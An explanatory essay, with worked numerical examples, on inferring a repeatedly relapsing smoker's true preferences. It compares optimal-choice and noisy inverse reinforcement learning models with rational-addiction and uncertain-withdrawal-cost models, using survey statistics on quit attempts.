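# What repeated failed attempts to quit reveal about a smoker's preferences

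## The smoker's record and the question it raises

A smoker who repeatedly tries to quit and fails is a hard case for anyone who infers what people value from what they do. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. The paper is about machine learning, where programs that recommend stories, adverts or jobs estimate people's likes from their past choices. Such a program could predict this person's behaviour very well, since a daily smoker will nearly always smoke tomorrow, and still be wrong about what the person values.

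Most methods of this kind assume that people choose what they think is best, apart from random slips. On that assumption, someone who keeps going back to cigarettes prefers to smoke. Evans and colleagues reply that human errors are often systematic. Random slips would go in both directions, so a contented smoker would sometimes quit for a month by mistake, but the lapses of a smoker who wants to quit all lead back to smoking. This smoker looks like an example of what philosophers call akrasia, which is acting freely against one's own judgement of what is best.

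The smoker's true preference is what the smoker values, as opposed to what the smoker does. Accounts of the case disagree about whether this is the desire of the moment, a considered judgement, or a plan made in advance. A person can hold all three at once, and they can conflict.

### How many smokers want to quit, try and succeed

About 25 million adults in the United States, a tenth of the adult population, still smoked in 2024, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Prevention & Early Detection Facts & Figures 2026* (2026). *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024) reports official figures for 2022 from a national household survey of 27,651 adults. It found that 67.7% of smokers wanted to stop completely, and 53.3% had tried within the past year, meaning that they had either quit or gone more than a day without smoking because they were trying to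 quit. Only 8.8% had recently succeeded, which required at least six months without cigarettes.

More recent figures come from the federal Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP). The share of smokers who tried to quit barely changed, from 56.0% in 2020 to 54.9% in 2024, while success in quitting rose from 8.5% to 11.4%. ODPHP's percentages are adjusted for age and those of VanFrank and colleagues are not, so the two series differ slightly even for the same year.

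The success figure is a share of all smokers, including those who never tried. Dividing the 2024 success figure by the 2024 figure for attempts suggests that about one in five people who tried had stayed off cigarettes for six months. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because someone who stopped three months before the interview counts as having tried but cannot yet count as having succeeded. But some people try several times a year, which would make the rate per attempt lower.

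British figures for 2025 look different. In University College London's Smoking Toolkit Study, 35% of those who had smoked in the past year tried to stop, and 29% of these succeeded, according to the trade magazine Convenience Store. Much of the contrast may come from the questions, since a stricter definition of trying would lower the share who tried and a looser definition of success would raise the share who succeeded. According to *Over a million quit smoking in 2025*, a release from the charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), the interviewers ask only about serious attempts, in which the person resolved never to smoke again. They count as a success anyone who is still not smoking at the time of the interview, even if the attempt began last week.

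Answers about wanting to quit depend even more on the wording. In Great Britain in 2024, 56.2% of smokers intended to quit, but only 24.4% intended to do so within three months, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Adult smoking habits in the UK* (2025). A YouGov poll for ASH, reported in Convenience Store, found that 53% wanted to stop and 22% "really" wanted to. *Challenges in legitimizing further measures against smoking in jurisdictions with robust infrastructure* objects to the usual claim that some 70% of smokers want to quit. Such estimates tend to rest on a single question, often one that allows only yes or no, or one where people in the middle of the scale are counted as wanting to quit. The article favours an index that combines how strongly people wish to quit, whether they expect to be smoking in future, whether they have a plan, and whether they have tried before.

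The objection has some support in the American data, where older smokers were more likely than younger ones to want to quit but less likely to have tried. VanFrank and colleagues found that 56.5% of smokers aged 18 to 24 wanted to quit and 74.4% had tried in the past year. At ages 45 to 64, 69.9% wanted to and 47.5% had tried. Part of the discrepancy arises because the figure for trying includes people who have already quit and the figure for wanting does not, and the estimate of wanting among the youngest group is imprecise. Still, neither figure can replace the other as a measure of what smokers value. Failure also depends on more than the smoker's wishes. Counselling and medication both raise the chance of success, but only 38.3% of those who tried used either.

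ODPHP states in *Increase past-year attempts to quit smoking in adults* that most people try to quit several times before they succeed, but it gives no specific number. Any number would depend on how well smokers remember old attempts and on whether a single morning without a cigarette counts as an attempt.

Regret is not among the seven indicators that VanFrank and colleagues report. Their survey shows that many smokers want to stop and try to, but not how many also have the regret that Evans and colleagues describe. The difference matters because regret concerns the past, so a smoker can feel it without wanting to quit. A smoker of sixty may bitterly regret the first cigarette and also think, perhaps correctly, that quitting now is not worth it.

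### Inferring preferences from choices

Economists use a number called utility to represent how much a person values an outcome. When the outcome is uncertain, they use expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Nobody can observe utility directly, but according to the idea of revealed preference, people's choices reveal it. For example, a customer who takes coffee when tea costs the same values the coffee more.

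That inference assumes that the customer knew there was tea and picked the drink he or she thought better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call an assumption of this sort a behavioural model. Such a model takes a person's preferences as input and gives the person's behaviour as output. To infer preferences, an observer runs the model backwards, looking for the preferences that would have produced the behaviour. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. In slides for a talk on their paper, Evans and colleagues mention it alongside what economists call structural estimation.

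The usual rule allows for some error. A person picks each available action *a* with a probability that grows with its expected utility, EU(*a*):

probability of *a* ∝ exp(α × EU(*a*))

The noise parameter α determines how closely choices follow utility. At α = 0, the person chooses at random. If one drink is better than the other by one unit of utility, a person with α = 1 picks the better drink 73% of the time, and a person with α = 5 picks it more than 99% of the time. In an optimal-choice model, people take the action with the highest expected utility, apart from random errors like these.

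Suppose an observer watches a customer get three cups of coffee, on three different days, from a machine that sells coffee and tea. The observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the customer values coffee one unit more than tea or tea one unit more than coffee, and takes α to be 1. A customer who prefers coffee would choose it all three times with probability 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.39. A customer who prefers tea would do so with probability about 0.02. The first probability is about twenty times the second, so the observer should be about 95% confident that the customer prefers coffee.

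Suppose someone has swapped the labels on the machine, so that pressing "tea" produces coffee. The customer has not noticed and drinks whatever comes out without complaint. By the same arithmetic, the same three cups now make it 95% likely that the customer prefers tea. The observed behaviour is the same, but the observer's model of how preferences lead to behaviour has changed.

Both observers also predict that the customer will probably choose coffee on the fourth day, and their predictions are equally good. They disagree only when somebody corrects the labels or asks which drink to bring the customer as a present. This is why accurate prediction was not enough for Evans and colleagues. Skalse and Abate make a similar distinction. Whether the inferred preferences are the real ones matters little if the aim is to imitate a person's behaviour, but it is essential if the aim is to learn what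 the person prefers.

### A smoker with ten opportunities to quit

A small numerical case makes it possible to compare models of the smoker on equal terms. It adapts an example from Skalse and Abate, in which a person may buy a gym membership at a cost of 1, then exercise at a cost of 16, and then enjoy a benefit worth 30. The person can also go home, which is worth 0, either instead of buying the membership or after buying it. For the smoker the steps are these:

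1. Buy nicotine patches and set a date for quitting, at a cost of 1.
2. Endure withdrawal, at a cost of 16.
3. Enjoy having quit, which is worth H.

At either step, the smoker may smoke as usual instead, which is worth 0 and ends that opportunity. An attempt means taking step 1. A relapse means returning to smoking before the benefit arrives, which here means at step 2. Each opportunity therefore has three possible outcomes.

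| What the smoker does | Total utility, without discounting |
|---|---|
| Smokes as usual from the start | 0 |
| Buys patches, then smokes as usual | −1 |
| Buys patches, endures withdrawal, has quit | H − 17 |

The zero is a reference point that already includes everything good and bad about ordinary smoking, so it does not mean that cigarettes give no pleasure or do no harm. H is the value the smoker places on having quit compared with carrying on, including health and money saved as well as any enjoyment given up. The units are arbitrary, so only the size of H relative to the costs matters.

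An observer knows everything in this set-up except H, which takes the place of the gym-goer's 30. Each model of the smoker has to yield an estimate of H. If the smoker gives later costs and benefits the same weight as immediate ones, quitting is worthwhile when H exceeds 17. Once the smoker has paid for the patches, that 1 can't be recovered, so going on is worthwhile when H exceeds 16.

The observer has a record of ten opportunities to quit. On four, the smoker smoked as usual from the start. On the other six, the smoker bought nicotine patches, set a quit date and relapsed.

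Such a record is plausible. If every attempt had the one-in-five chance of success that the American figures for 2024 roughly suggest, and if one failure made the next no more or less likely, about a quarter of the people who tried six times would fail every time. Strings of failures should be more common than this calculation implies, because some smokers find quitting much harder than others. The example also uses a broader definition of an attempt than the surveys do. It counts buying patches on Friday and smoking again on Saturday morning as an attempt, but the American statistics would not.

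The example makes several simplifying assumptions, and some explanations of the smoker's behaviour depend on dropping one of them. H and the costs stay the same across all ten opportunities. The smoker knows what withdrawal will be like, and anyone who endures it quits for good. The observer has only a record of the smoker's actions and has not asked about wishes, plans or regrets.

The smoker therefore took the path worth −1 six times. That path is worse than never starting, whatever the value of H. The observer has to work out from this record whether H is above or below 17, even though the smoker has never reached step 3.

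## Why a model of optimal choice concludes that the smoker prefers to smoke

In an optimal-choice model, the smoker's true preference is one stable ranking of outcomes by utility. An observer who uses this model therefore has to explain both the attempts to quit and the relapses with a single value of H, even though the attempts suggest that H is high and the relapses suggest that it is low.

### From actions to utilities

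Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The observer needs to know which situations can arise, which actions are available and where each action leads. In a 2017 essay on the method's pitfalls, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a driver parking a car, where the situations are the car's possible positions and the actions are the signals to the steering wheel and the brake. For the smoker, the situations are having an opportunity to quit, having bought the patches, and having quit.

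Different reward functions can often explain the same actions. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), combine prior knowledge with the evidence of a person's actions to give every candidate a probability. Evans and colleagues use the name Bayesian inverse planning for work of this kind. The coffee example was a small case of it. For the smoker, the observer begins with a probability for each possible value of H, called the prior. The likelihood of a value of H is the probability of the whole record if that value is correct. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives the posterior probabilities:

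P(H | record) ∝ P(H) × P(record | H)

The observer calculates the probability of each action with the same rule as before, called softmax choice or Boltzmann rationality in computer science. The smoker's case is harder than the coffee machine example because the value of buying patches depends on what happens afterwards. The observer works backwards, first calculating how likely the smoker is to endure withdrawal and then using that probability to value an attempt to quit. This assumes that the smoker also correctly foresees the chance of relapse.

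Near-optimal choice is still a standard assumption. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) call this assumption a big limitation in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* when people are still learning to act well, like someone who samples film genres before settling on thrillers. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* lists perfect optimality and Boltzmann rationality among the most common models of behaviour, but warns that the real link between human preferences and behaviour is much more complex.

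### Without noise, no value of H fits

Suppose the smoker always takes the better action. Continuing at step 2 is worthwhile when H exceeds 16, so a relapse means that H is at most 16.

At step 1, the smoker can foresee that choice. If H is 16 or less, going on to quit brings no gain, so buying patches only loses 1. An attempt makes sense only if the smoker will carry it through, and then it is worth H − 17. The attempt therefore means that H is at least 17, while a relapse means that H is at most 16, so a single attempt followed by a relapse rules out every value of H.

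The contradiction would disappear if the smoker were unsure how bad withdrawal would be, or got something out of trying to quit. It would also disappear if the observer did not know the costs, because the observer could then suppose that the smoker cares about nothing, and any behaviour is optimal for a person who is indifferent between all actions.

Impatience might seem to offer a way out, since withdrawal comes before the benefit. The usual way to represent it is exponential discounting, which multiplies utility by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. Seen from step 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16γ + γ²H. Trying is therefore worthwhile only if

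γ(γH − 16) > 1

At step 2, the smoker has already paid for the patches, so enduring withdrawal is worth γH − 16. If γ times this amount is more than 1, the amount itself must be more than 1. So anyone with a good reason to start quitting has a good reason to continue, however impatient they are.

With γ = 0.9, for instance, starting is worthwhile when H is above about 19.0, and continuing when H is above about 17.8. A smoker with H = 18.5 would go through withdrawal if someone else supplied the patches, but wouldn't buy them. Exponential impatience can explain why someone never tries to quit, but not why they try and then give up. Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, states the general result that people who maximise a stable utility function with exponential discounting do not reverse their plans in this way.

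### With noise, the attempts become mistakes

If the model allows for random mistakes, buying patches and relapsing no longer contradict each other, because any action has some chance of happening. The observer then has to decide whether the smoker wanted to quit and relapsed by mistake, or did not want to quit and bought patches by mistake.

When α = 1 and H is far below 16, the smoker is almost certain to relapse after starting an attempt, so an attempt is worth about −1 and smoking as usual is worth 0. The softmax rule gives the attempt a probability of 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. If H is 20 instead, the smoker starts an attempt 95% of the time and relapses in only 2% of those attempts.

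The table compares five values of H that the observer considers equally likely at the outset.

| H | Chance of an attempt | Chance of relapse after starting | Likelihood of the record, compared with H = 0 | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | over 0.999 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.998 | 0.94 | 47% |
| 15 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 3% |
| 18 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.00003 | about 0.001% |
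| 20 | 0.95 | 0.02 | about 10⁻¹² | practically 0 |

The observer ends up almost certain that quitting is not worth the withdrawal to this smoker. Any value of H well below 16 fits the record about equally well, whether it is 10, 0 or −50. "Prefers to smoke" therefore has a limited meaning here, because a smoker with H = 10 would be glad to have quit, but not glad enough to make withdrawal worthwhile.

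The relapses affect the estimate of H more than the attempts do because relapsing would be a much bigger mistake for a smoker who prefers to quit than starting an attempt would be for one who prefers to smoke. If the observer looked only at how often the smoker started, the best estimate of H would be about 17.7, which gives a 60% chance of an attempt. But at that value each relapse has a probability of only 0.16, and six in a row have a probability of about 1 in 63,000. Moving H far below 16 makes the relapses almost certain, while the pattern of six starts and four refusals becomes only about eleven times less probable. That drop is small because patches are cheap, so starting an attempt is a minor mistake, and softmax choice makes minor mistakes common.

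When H is well below 16, the chance of an attempt is 0.27 regardless of H's exact value, so the attempts carry no information about how much the smoker values having quit. An observer could watch the smoker buy patches and set a quit date, and attribute both to random error.

However, the fit is not very good. With a 0.27 chance of an attempt each time, ten opportunities should produce about three attempts, and six or more would occur only about 3% of the time. This might make a careful observer doubt the model, but the posterior probabilities do not show how poor the fit is, because they only compare values of H with one another.

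Estimating α from the record as well makes the inference worse. A lower α makes six attempts more probable, but it also makes consistent relapse less probable unless the smoker would lose a great deal by quitting. The record is about seven times more probable with α = 0.1 and H = −34 than with any H at α = 1. Those better-fitting values describe a smoker who acts largely at random and would hate to have quit.

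*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) describes a similar problem with a graduate student who loses sleep to meet a deadline and then misses it. The obvious explanation is that the student underestimated how long the paper would take. But if errors are random, the student could equally have overestimated the time and wanted to finish even later. To choose between these explanations, an observer has to know that people tend to underestimate how long work takes. Similarly, an observer of the smoker would have to know that people who relapse are more often giving in to temptation than people who buy patches.

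In their online book, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and two colleagues also object to noise as an explanation because large errors in one part of life do not imply random behaviour everywhere. One of their examples is a person who smokes every week while using patches and throwing cigarettes away. If this person had α = 1, their other choices with similar stakes should look just as erratic. They would take the less-liked of two lunches about a quarter of the time when the difference mattered as much as the price of the patches. An observer could check this, but would need a record that covers more than smoking.

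### A task left until the last day

Steinhardt and Evans show how the same error can build up day by day. In their simulation, an observer watches Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 and brings a reward R, which the observer must infer. Each day of delay reduces the reward slightly. Alice waits until the ninth day to do the work.

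Someone who chose optimally and made no slips would work on the first day or never, because waiting gains nothing. But people often put off tasks they care about, so Steinhardt and Evans compared two models. The "Optimal" model allowed only for softmax noise of unknown strength. The "Possibly Discounting" model also allowed Alice to be a hyperbolic discounter, who gives extra weight to whatever is immediate, and it included the Optimal model as a special case.

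In the online book's code, R could take eight equally likely values, from 0.5 to 8, and only the lowest was less than the cost of the work. So before Alice did anything, the task had a seven-in-eight chance of being worth doing, and the average estimate of R was about 4.4.

After Alice had waited six days, the Optimal model assigned a very high probability to her valuing the reward less than she disliked the work. The Possibly Discounting model never assigned this a high probability. With two days left, according to the book, the Optimal model gave only a 0.005 probability that she would do the work at the last minute, against about 0.2 for the other model. The Possibly Discounting model's figure was no higher because it also allowed for the possibility that Alice did not care about the task, or that her bias was strong enough to make her skip the last day too.

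Then Alice did the work. Under the Optimal model, a person who did not care would hardly ever do this, and a careful person who did care would not have waited, so the remaining explanation was that Alice behaved very randomly. Random behaviour reveals little about what a person values, so the average estimate of R returned to roughly its starting value. Under the Possibly Discounting model, the noise estimate barely changed and the reward estimate ended up much higher.

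Steinhardt and Evans's simulation shows how much the inference depends on which explanations the observer allows. They chose Alice's behaviour themselves, so the simulation is not evidence about how often people procrastinate for the same reason as Alice. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) go further in modelling the source of a person's errors. In *More than Irrational*, they simulated people with fading memories finding their way around, and recovered the limits of their memory from fewer than 100 steps.

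Alice eventually finishes her task, which changes the Optimal model's estimate. The smoker never quits for good, so more evidence of the same kind would only make the observer more certain that the smoker prefers to smoke. If ten more opportunities brought the same mixture of attempts and relapses, the likelihood of H = 18 compared with H = 0 would fall from about 1 in 37,000 to less than 1 in a billion.

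### What accurate prediction misses

Testing the model's predictions may not expose the mistake. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys the boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day correctly, but with a few small errors about the plan, it would score lower than the first model, which is wrong about the person's values.

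The smoker's record is even less helpful, because every opportunity ended with the smoker still smoking. An observer who believes that H is 0 and one who believes that H is 30 can predict the next outcome equally well, like the two observers of the coffee machine.

Predicting behaviour in more detail might help. A person working towards a goal probably works differently from one who enjoys the work, and a smoker who wants to quit may try at different times and in different ways from one who buys patches by accident. Steinhardt and Evans accept this but doubt that more detail always helps. In their example from language research, models that used only the preceding words predicted the next word better than models that represented grammatical structure, although linguists had good reason to think the structure was real.

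The difference matters more when circumstances change. Suppose a new treatment eliminates withdrawal and costs no more than the patches. Quitting is now worth H − 1. A smoker with H = 10 should take the treatment, and a smoker with H = 0 should usually refuse it. The old record fits both values almost equally well, so an observer who predicted relapse perfectly would have little idea whether the smoker would accept the treatment.

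Even a correct prediction about the treatment might not show what the smoker values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about the health effects, or may believe that he would inevitably go back to cigarettes. Bob would act like someone who values smoking whether or not the treatment existed, but they argue that this would not show that he values it.

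This mistake has practical consequences when someone uses the inferred preference to decide how to help a person. Peysakhovich simulated people who could walk to a donut or to a kale smoothie. In this model, a fast, automatic system favors the donut. A slower, deliberate system values the smoothie at 1 and the donut at −1, but overriding the automatic system takes effort, which subtracts up to 5 from the smoothie's value. A person standing next to the donut therefore eats it, because the donut's −1 is better than the smoothie's −4.

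Peysakhovich then tried to recover these preferences from 50 simulated walks from every possible starting point. An analysis that assumed rational choice inferred that the simulated people liked donuts, even with plenty of data and the correct discount rates. A designer who relied on it would offer a donut rather than nothing, which would leave the person worse off by the standards of the deliberate system. Analyses that used the correct two-system model recovered the preferences well, but one version of the two-system model also gave wrong results when applied to people who followed the other version.

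Peysakhovich explicitly assumes that the deliberate system's utility is the person's true utility, and the conclusion that the donut offer is harmful depends on this assumption. Someone who thought that enjoying the donut also counted could judge the offer differently. Steinhardt and Evans judge Bob's case similarly. They would expect an AI system assisting him not to offer him cigarettes at random moments, and they say this would not be paternalism, because the system would not be imposing anyone else's values on him.

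In the running example, a helper who believed that H was 0 would advise the smoker to stop buying patches. By that estimate, the six attempts wasted six units of utility, and it would be kindest to prevent a seventh. If H were actually 30, successful quitting would be worth 13 even after paying for the patches and going through withdrawal. The smoker would then need help with step 2, but the helper would be discouraging step 1.

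## Rational explanations of repeated failed attempts

An attempt followed by a relapse rules out every value of H only if the smoker knows exactly what quitting involves. Economists who defend the rationality of addicts drop that assumption and let past smoking affect what a cigarette is worth to the smoker today. They keep the rest of the optimal-choice model, in which the smoker's true preference is a stable utility function. The decision to quit then depends on the smoker's smoking history and on their beliefs about what quitting will be like.

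### How past smoking enters a rational plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, claim that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that addicts look ahead and follow a consistent plan to maximise utility over time. In their model, smoking builds up a stock of past consumption, which fades at a constant rate δ:

change in stock = smoking now − δ × stock

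As a smoker's stock of past smoking grows, the same number of cigarettes gives less satisfaction (tolerance), but one more cigarette adds more (reinforcement). A heavy smoker may therefore enjoy the day's cigarettes less than a beginner does but miss a skipped cigarette more.

Reinforcement alone would not make a rational person smoke more and more. Each cigarette also adds to future harm, and someone who looks ahead counts that harm as part of the price. Smoking now leads to more smoking later only if the growing appeal of cigarettes outweighs the growing harm. In simplified symbols, Becker and Murphy's condition is

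(σ + 2δ) × R > M

Here σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, R is how much a larger stock raises the value of another cigarette, and M is how quickly the harm from each addition grows as the stock grows. Economists call this adjacent complementarity. Impatient people meet the condition more easily, but a perfectly patient person can meet it too if R is large enough.

When the complementarity is strong, a small difference in the stock can decide whether someone becomes a smoker. Suppose that half the stock fades each year, and that the person's best plan is to smoke five units less than the current stock. At a stock of 10, the person smokes 5 units and 5 fade, so the stock stays at 10. At 11, the person smokes 6 and 5.5 fade, so the stock grows to 11.5 and then to 12.25. At 9, the stock falls to 8.5 and keeps shrinking. A stock of 10 is therefore an unstable steady state.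 In a fuller version of the model, smoking that rises from this point eventually levels off at a higher, stable amount.

Becker and Murphy use unstable steady states to explain why few people smoke lightly for years and why a passing event can have lasting effects. A teenager under peer pressure or a soldier in Vietnam may build up a large enough stock of past consumption to stay addicted after the pressure has gone.

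The same reasoning explains why quitting is often abrupt. If the complementarity is stronger still, the smoker's best plan changes suddenly at a critical stock. A smoker just above it expects to smoke heavily in future, which makes smoking now more worthwhile, while a smoker just below it expects to stop soon and so has much less reason to smoke now. Cutting down slowly is then worse than either smoking heavily or stopping quickly. Becker and Murphy conclude that strong addictions end only when the smoker quits "cold turkey", accepting a large short-term loss for a larger long-term gain.

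So far the model explains smoking and sudden quitting, but not failed attempts to quit. Dragone and Raggi (2021) point out in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox* that a rational addict carries out the best plan unless new information arrives. Becker and Murphy suggest two things that could upset a plan. Stressful events such as divorce or unemployment can restart an addiction, and smokers may not know which method of quitting suits them. They describe an addict who goes to a smoking clinic, finds it doesn't help, and then tries chewing gum and jogging. If quitting is painful and nobody knows in advance what will make it less so, failed attempts should be common.

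"A Theory of Rational Addiction" also shows that cycles of overeating and dieting can be optimal if eating increases both appetite and weight, and the appetite fades faster than the weight comes off. A smoker might similarly take breaks to let the lungs recover. But that smoker would intend to start again, and would have no reason to buy patches and then resume smoking before getting the benefit.

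Some smokers say they want to quit but cannot. Becker and Murphy consider this no different from single people saying they want to marry but cannot. In their view, these smokers will quit once they find a way to raise the long-term benefits sufficiently above the short-term costs. The smoker therefore prefers smoking to quitting now, but would prefer quitting if those costs were low enough. Becker and Murphy add that unhappy addicts would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from consuming. However, this claim follows from the assumption that addicts maximise utility, so it cannot be evidence for that assumption.

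### Evidence from cigarette prices

The theory makes a testable prediction. If people expect cigarettes to cost more next year, a rational addict should smoke less this year, because a habit built up now will be more expensive to maintain. A smoker who ignores the future would not react until the price changed.

Becker and Murphy already had some evidence that smokers look ahead. They cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. Among men aged 21 to 24, the smoking rate fell by over a third between 1964 and 1975, although the diseases smoking causes were decades away for them. These declines make it hard to believe that most smokers ignored the future, but they do not show that smokers gave it as much weight as an optimal plan requires.

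In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) tested the prediction about prices with data from American states for 1955 to 1985. Consumption in a given year was lower when past or future prices were higher, as the theory implies. The long-run response to a price change was almost twice the short-run response, which also fits the theory, because a smoker's stock of past consumption takes time to adjust.

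Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, doubt that this test measured what smokers expected. Only 8 of the 160 changes in state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996 became law more than a year before they took effect, so smokers would have needed a remarkable ability to forecast prices. Consumption might also appear to respond to future prices if prices rose most in the states where smoking was already falling fastest. When Gruber and Köszegi extended the data and allowed each state its own trend, the result changed sign, and higher taxes next year were associated with more smoking this year. Using taxes that states had announced but not yet imposed, they did find that smokers look ahead, but a model of people who reverse their plans also fits that finding.

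Auld and Grootendorst (2004) raised another objection in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*. They applied the standard test for rational addiction to milk, eggs and oranges, and all three appeared to be addictive. In their Canadian data, milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes. Their simulations showed that the test tends to find addiction in any product whose consumption changes slowly from year to year.

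Dragone and Raggi traced the problem to the usual equation, which explains this year's consumption partly by next year's and so gives unstable estimates. They ran the same Canadian data through an equation that instead uses last year's consumption and the prices in each year. Only cigarettes passed the test, because next year's price made no statistically significant difference for the three foods.

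This saves the theory from the absurd result, but only narrowly. Dragone and Raggi count a response in either direction to future prices as a sign that people look ahead, since they may stock up before a price rise. The estimate for milk was 1.7 times its standard error, just short of the loosest significance threshold they used. A national total is also weak evidence about a person who has bought patches six times. Smokers could respond sensibly to next year's price and still relapse against their better judgement.

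### Regret and the cost of quitting

Smokers' regret looks like a further difficulty for a theory in which everyone chooses optimally. Orphanides and Zervos (1995), in *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret*, explain it by assuming that only some people can consume an addictive product with little harm, and that people do not know in advance how addictive it will be for them. Each person starts with a belief about the risk and revises it correctly from experience.

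Suppose smoking is worth 5 to someone who does not become addicted and −20 to someone who does. A teenager who thinks the risk of addiction is 10% expects a gain of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, and starts. One who thinks it is 30% expects a loss of 2.5, and doesn't start. If the first teenager becomes addicted, they will regret having started, just as someone may regret a sensible bet that lost. The people most likely to end up with this regret are those who believed that "it could not happen to them".

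Suranovic (2005), in *An Economic Model of Youth Smoking*, objects that this kind of regret can begin only when the smoker suffers some bad consequence, whereas many smokers regret starting long before that. The objection is strong if the consequence has to be illness, but weaker if it can be a first failed attempt to quit, which can come within a year or two of starting. Either way, the theory explains only regret about starting, and a smoker who feels it may keep smoking because quitting has become too hard.

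*An economic theory of cigarette addiction* (Suranovic, Goldfarb and Leonard, 1999) examines the discomfort of quitting and uses it to explain the "unhappy smoker". In its model, smokers consider each year the pleasure of smoking, the expected harm to their health, and the withdrawal they would suffer by cutting down. Withdrawal is worse for larger cuts and for people who have smoked more in the past. A later paper by Suranovic extends the model to teenagers.

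In one simulation, a light smoker starts at 15 and is at first better off than a non-smoker. From about age 20 he is worse off than if he had never smoked, but he doesn't quit until he is 34. Quitting would make him even more miserable for a year, and the harm to his health outweighs that year only when he is older and the harm is closer. For a heavier smoker, the unhappy period runs from about 25 to 39. Both smokers quit all at once, and within about five years they are nearly as well off as people who never smoked. In the running example, the unhappy smoker is one whose H is between 0 and 16.

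Smokers are only partly rational in this account. Suranovic's smokers decide one year at a time and do not work out how smoking today will affect their later choices, so they can start a habit that makes their lives worse as a whole. They also never fail at quitting, because they know how bad withdrawal will be and wait to quit until the benefits outweigh it.

### When the smoker cannot know how hard quitting will be

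A small change to the running example combines uncertainty with quitting costs. Suppose that withdrawal costs 10 with probability 0.15 and 25 otherwise, and that the smoker learns which only at step 2, after paying 1 for the patches. The withdrawal cost is drawn anew for each attempt, since work may be calm one month and frantic the next, or a new method may happen to suit the smoker.

At step 2, a smoker with H between 10 and 25 will go on if withdrawal is easy and go back to cigarettes if it is hard. At step 1, an attempt is therefore worth

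−1 + 0.15 × (H − 10)

This is positive when H is above about 16.7. When H is between 16.7 and 25, the best policy is to try every time and give up 85% of the time. The probability of six failed attempts in a row is 0.85⁶, or about 0.38, so the smoker's run of failures would not be unusual.

The average disutility of withdrawal is now 22.75, up from 16 in the original version. A smoker with H = 20 would never accept that average. Trying is still worthwhile for this smoker because the patches are cheap and the smoker can abandon the attempt. Each attempt has an expected gain of 0.5, even though it usually fails.

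The four times the smoker didn't try to quit still need explaining, since a smoker who made no mistakes would have tried all ten times. Perhaps the smoker already knew those were bad months. Alternatively, the observer can allow for random mistakes, as before. The table compares the result with the earlier one, changing only the assumption about how hard withdrawal is.

| H | Chance of an attempt | Chance of relapse after starting | Posterior, known cost | Posterior, uncertain cost |
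|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | over 0.999 | 50% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 47% | 5% |
| 15 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 3% | 20% |
| 18 | 0.55 | 0.85 | about 0.001% | 33% |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.84 | practically 0 | 33% |

Both chances in the table assume the uncertain cost. A smoker with H = 18 now relapses 85% of the time without making a mistake, so the relapses are much weaker evidence against a high H than before, and the attempts matter more. The observer is now about two-thirds confident that H is 18 or 20.

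Under this model, the smoker prefers to quit if quitting proves easy and to smoke otherwise. Both "prefers to smoke" and "wants to quit" leave out half of that preference. Advising the smoker to stop buying patches would be a mistake, and it would be more useful to find out beforehand which attempts will be easy. With H = 20, a free and reliable test for this would raise the expected value of each opportunity from 0.5 to 1.35, because the smoker would buy patches only when the attempt was going to be easy.

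Even the upper limit of 25 depends on treating each opportunity separately. A smoker who meets a hard withdrawal could give up and wait for an easy one. That would take 6.7 more attempts on average, for a total cost of 6.7 + 10 = 16.7, against 25 for pressing on now. If there are plenty of further opportunities and delay does little harm, the smoker does best to relapse whenever withdrawal is hard, however much they value having quit. The record then sets no upper limit on H.

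### Failures of execution and planning

In the uncertain-difficulty model, the smoker chooses each relapse. Other failures are not choices, and people readily infer the goal behind them rather than assuming that the person wanted to fail. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) describes an experiment in which 18-month-old children watched an adult try and fail to do something simple, such as pulling a toy dumbbell apart. When the children got the toy, they usually pulled it apart, although they had never seen anyone succeed.

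*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2020) presents a method that lets a computer infer a person's goal from their actions, even when their plan fails. The method assumes that people plan only a limited distance ahead, act, and then plan again. Someone who plans this way can reach a dead end while pursuing something they want, so an observer can infer the goal even from a plan that could never have worked.

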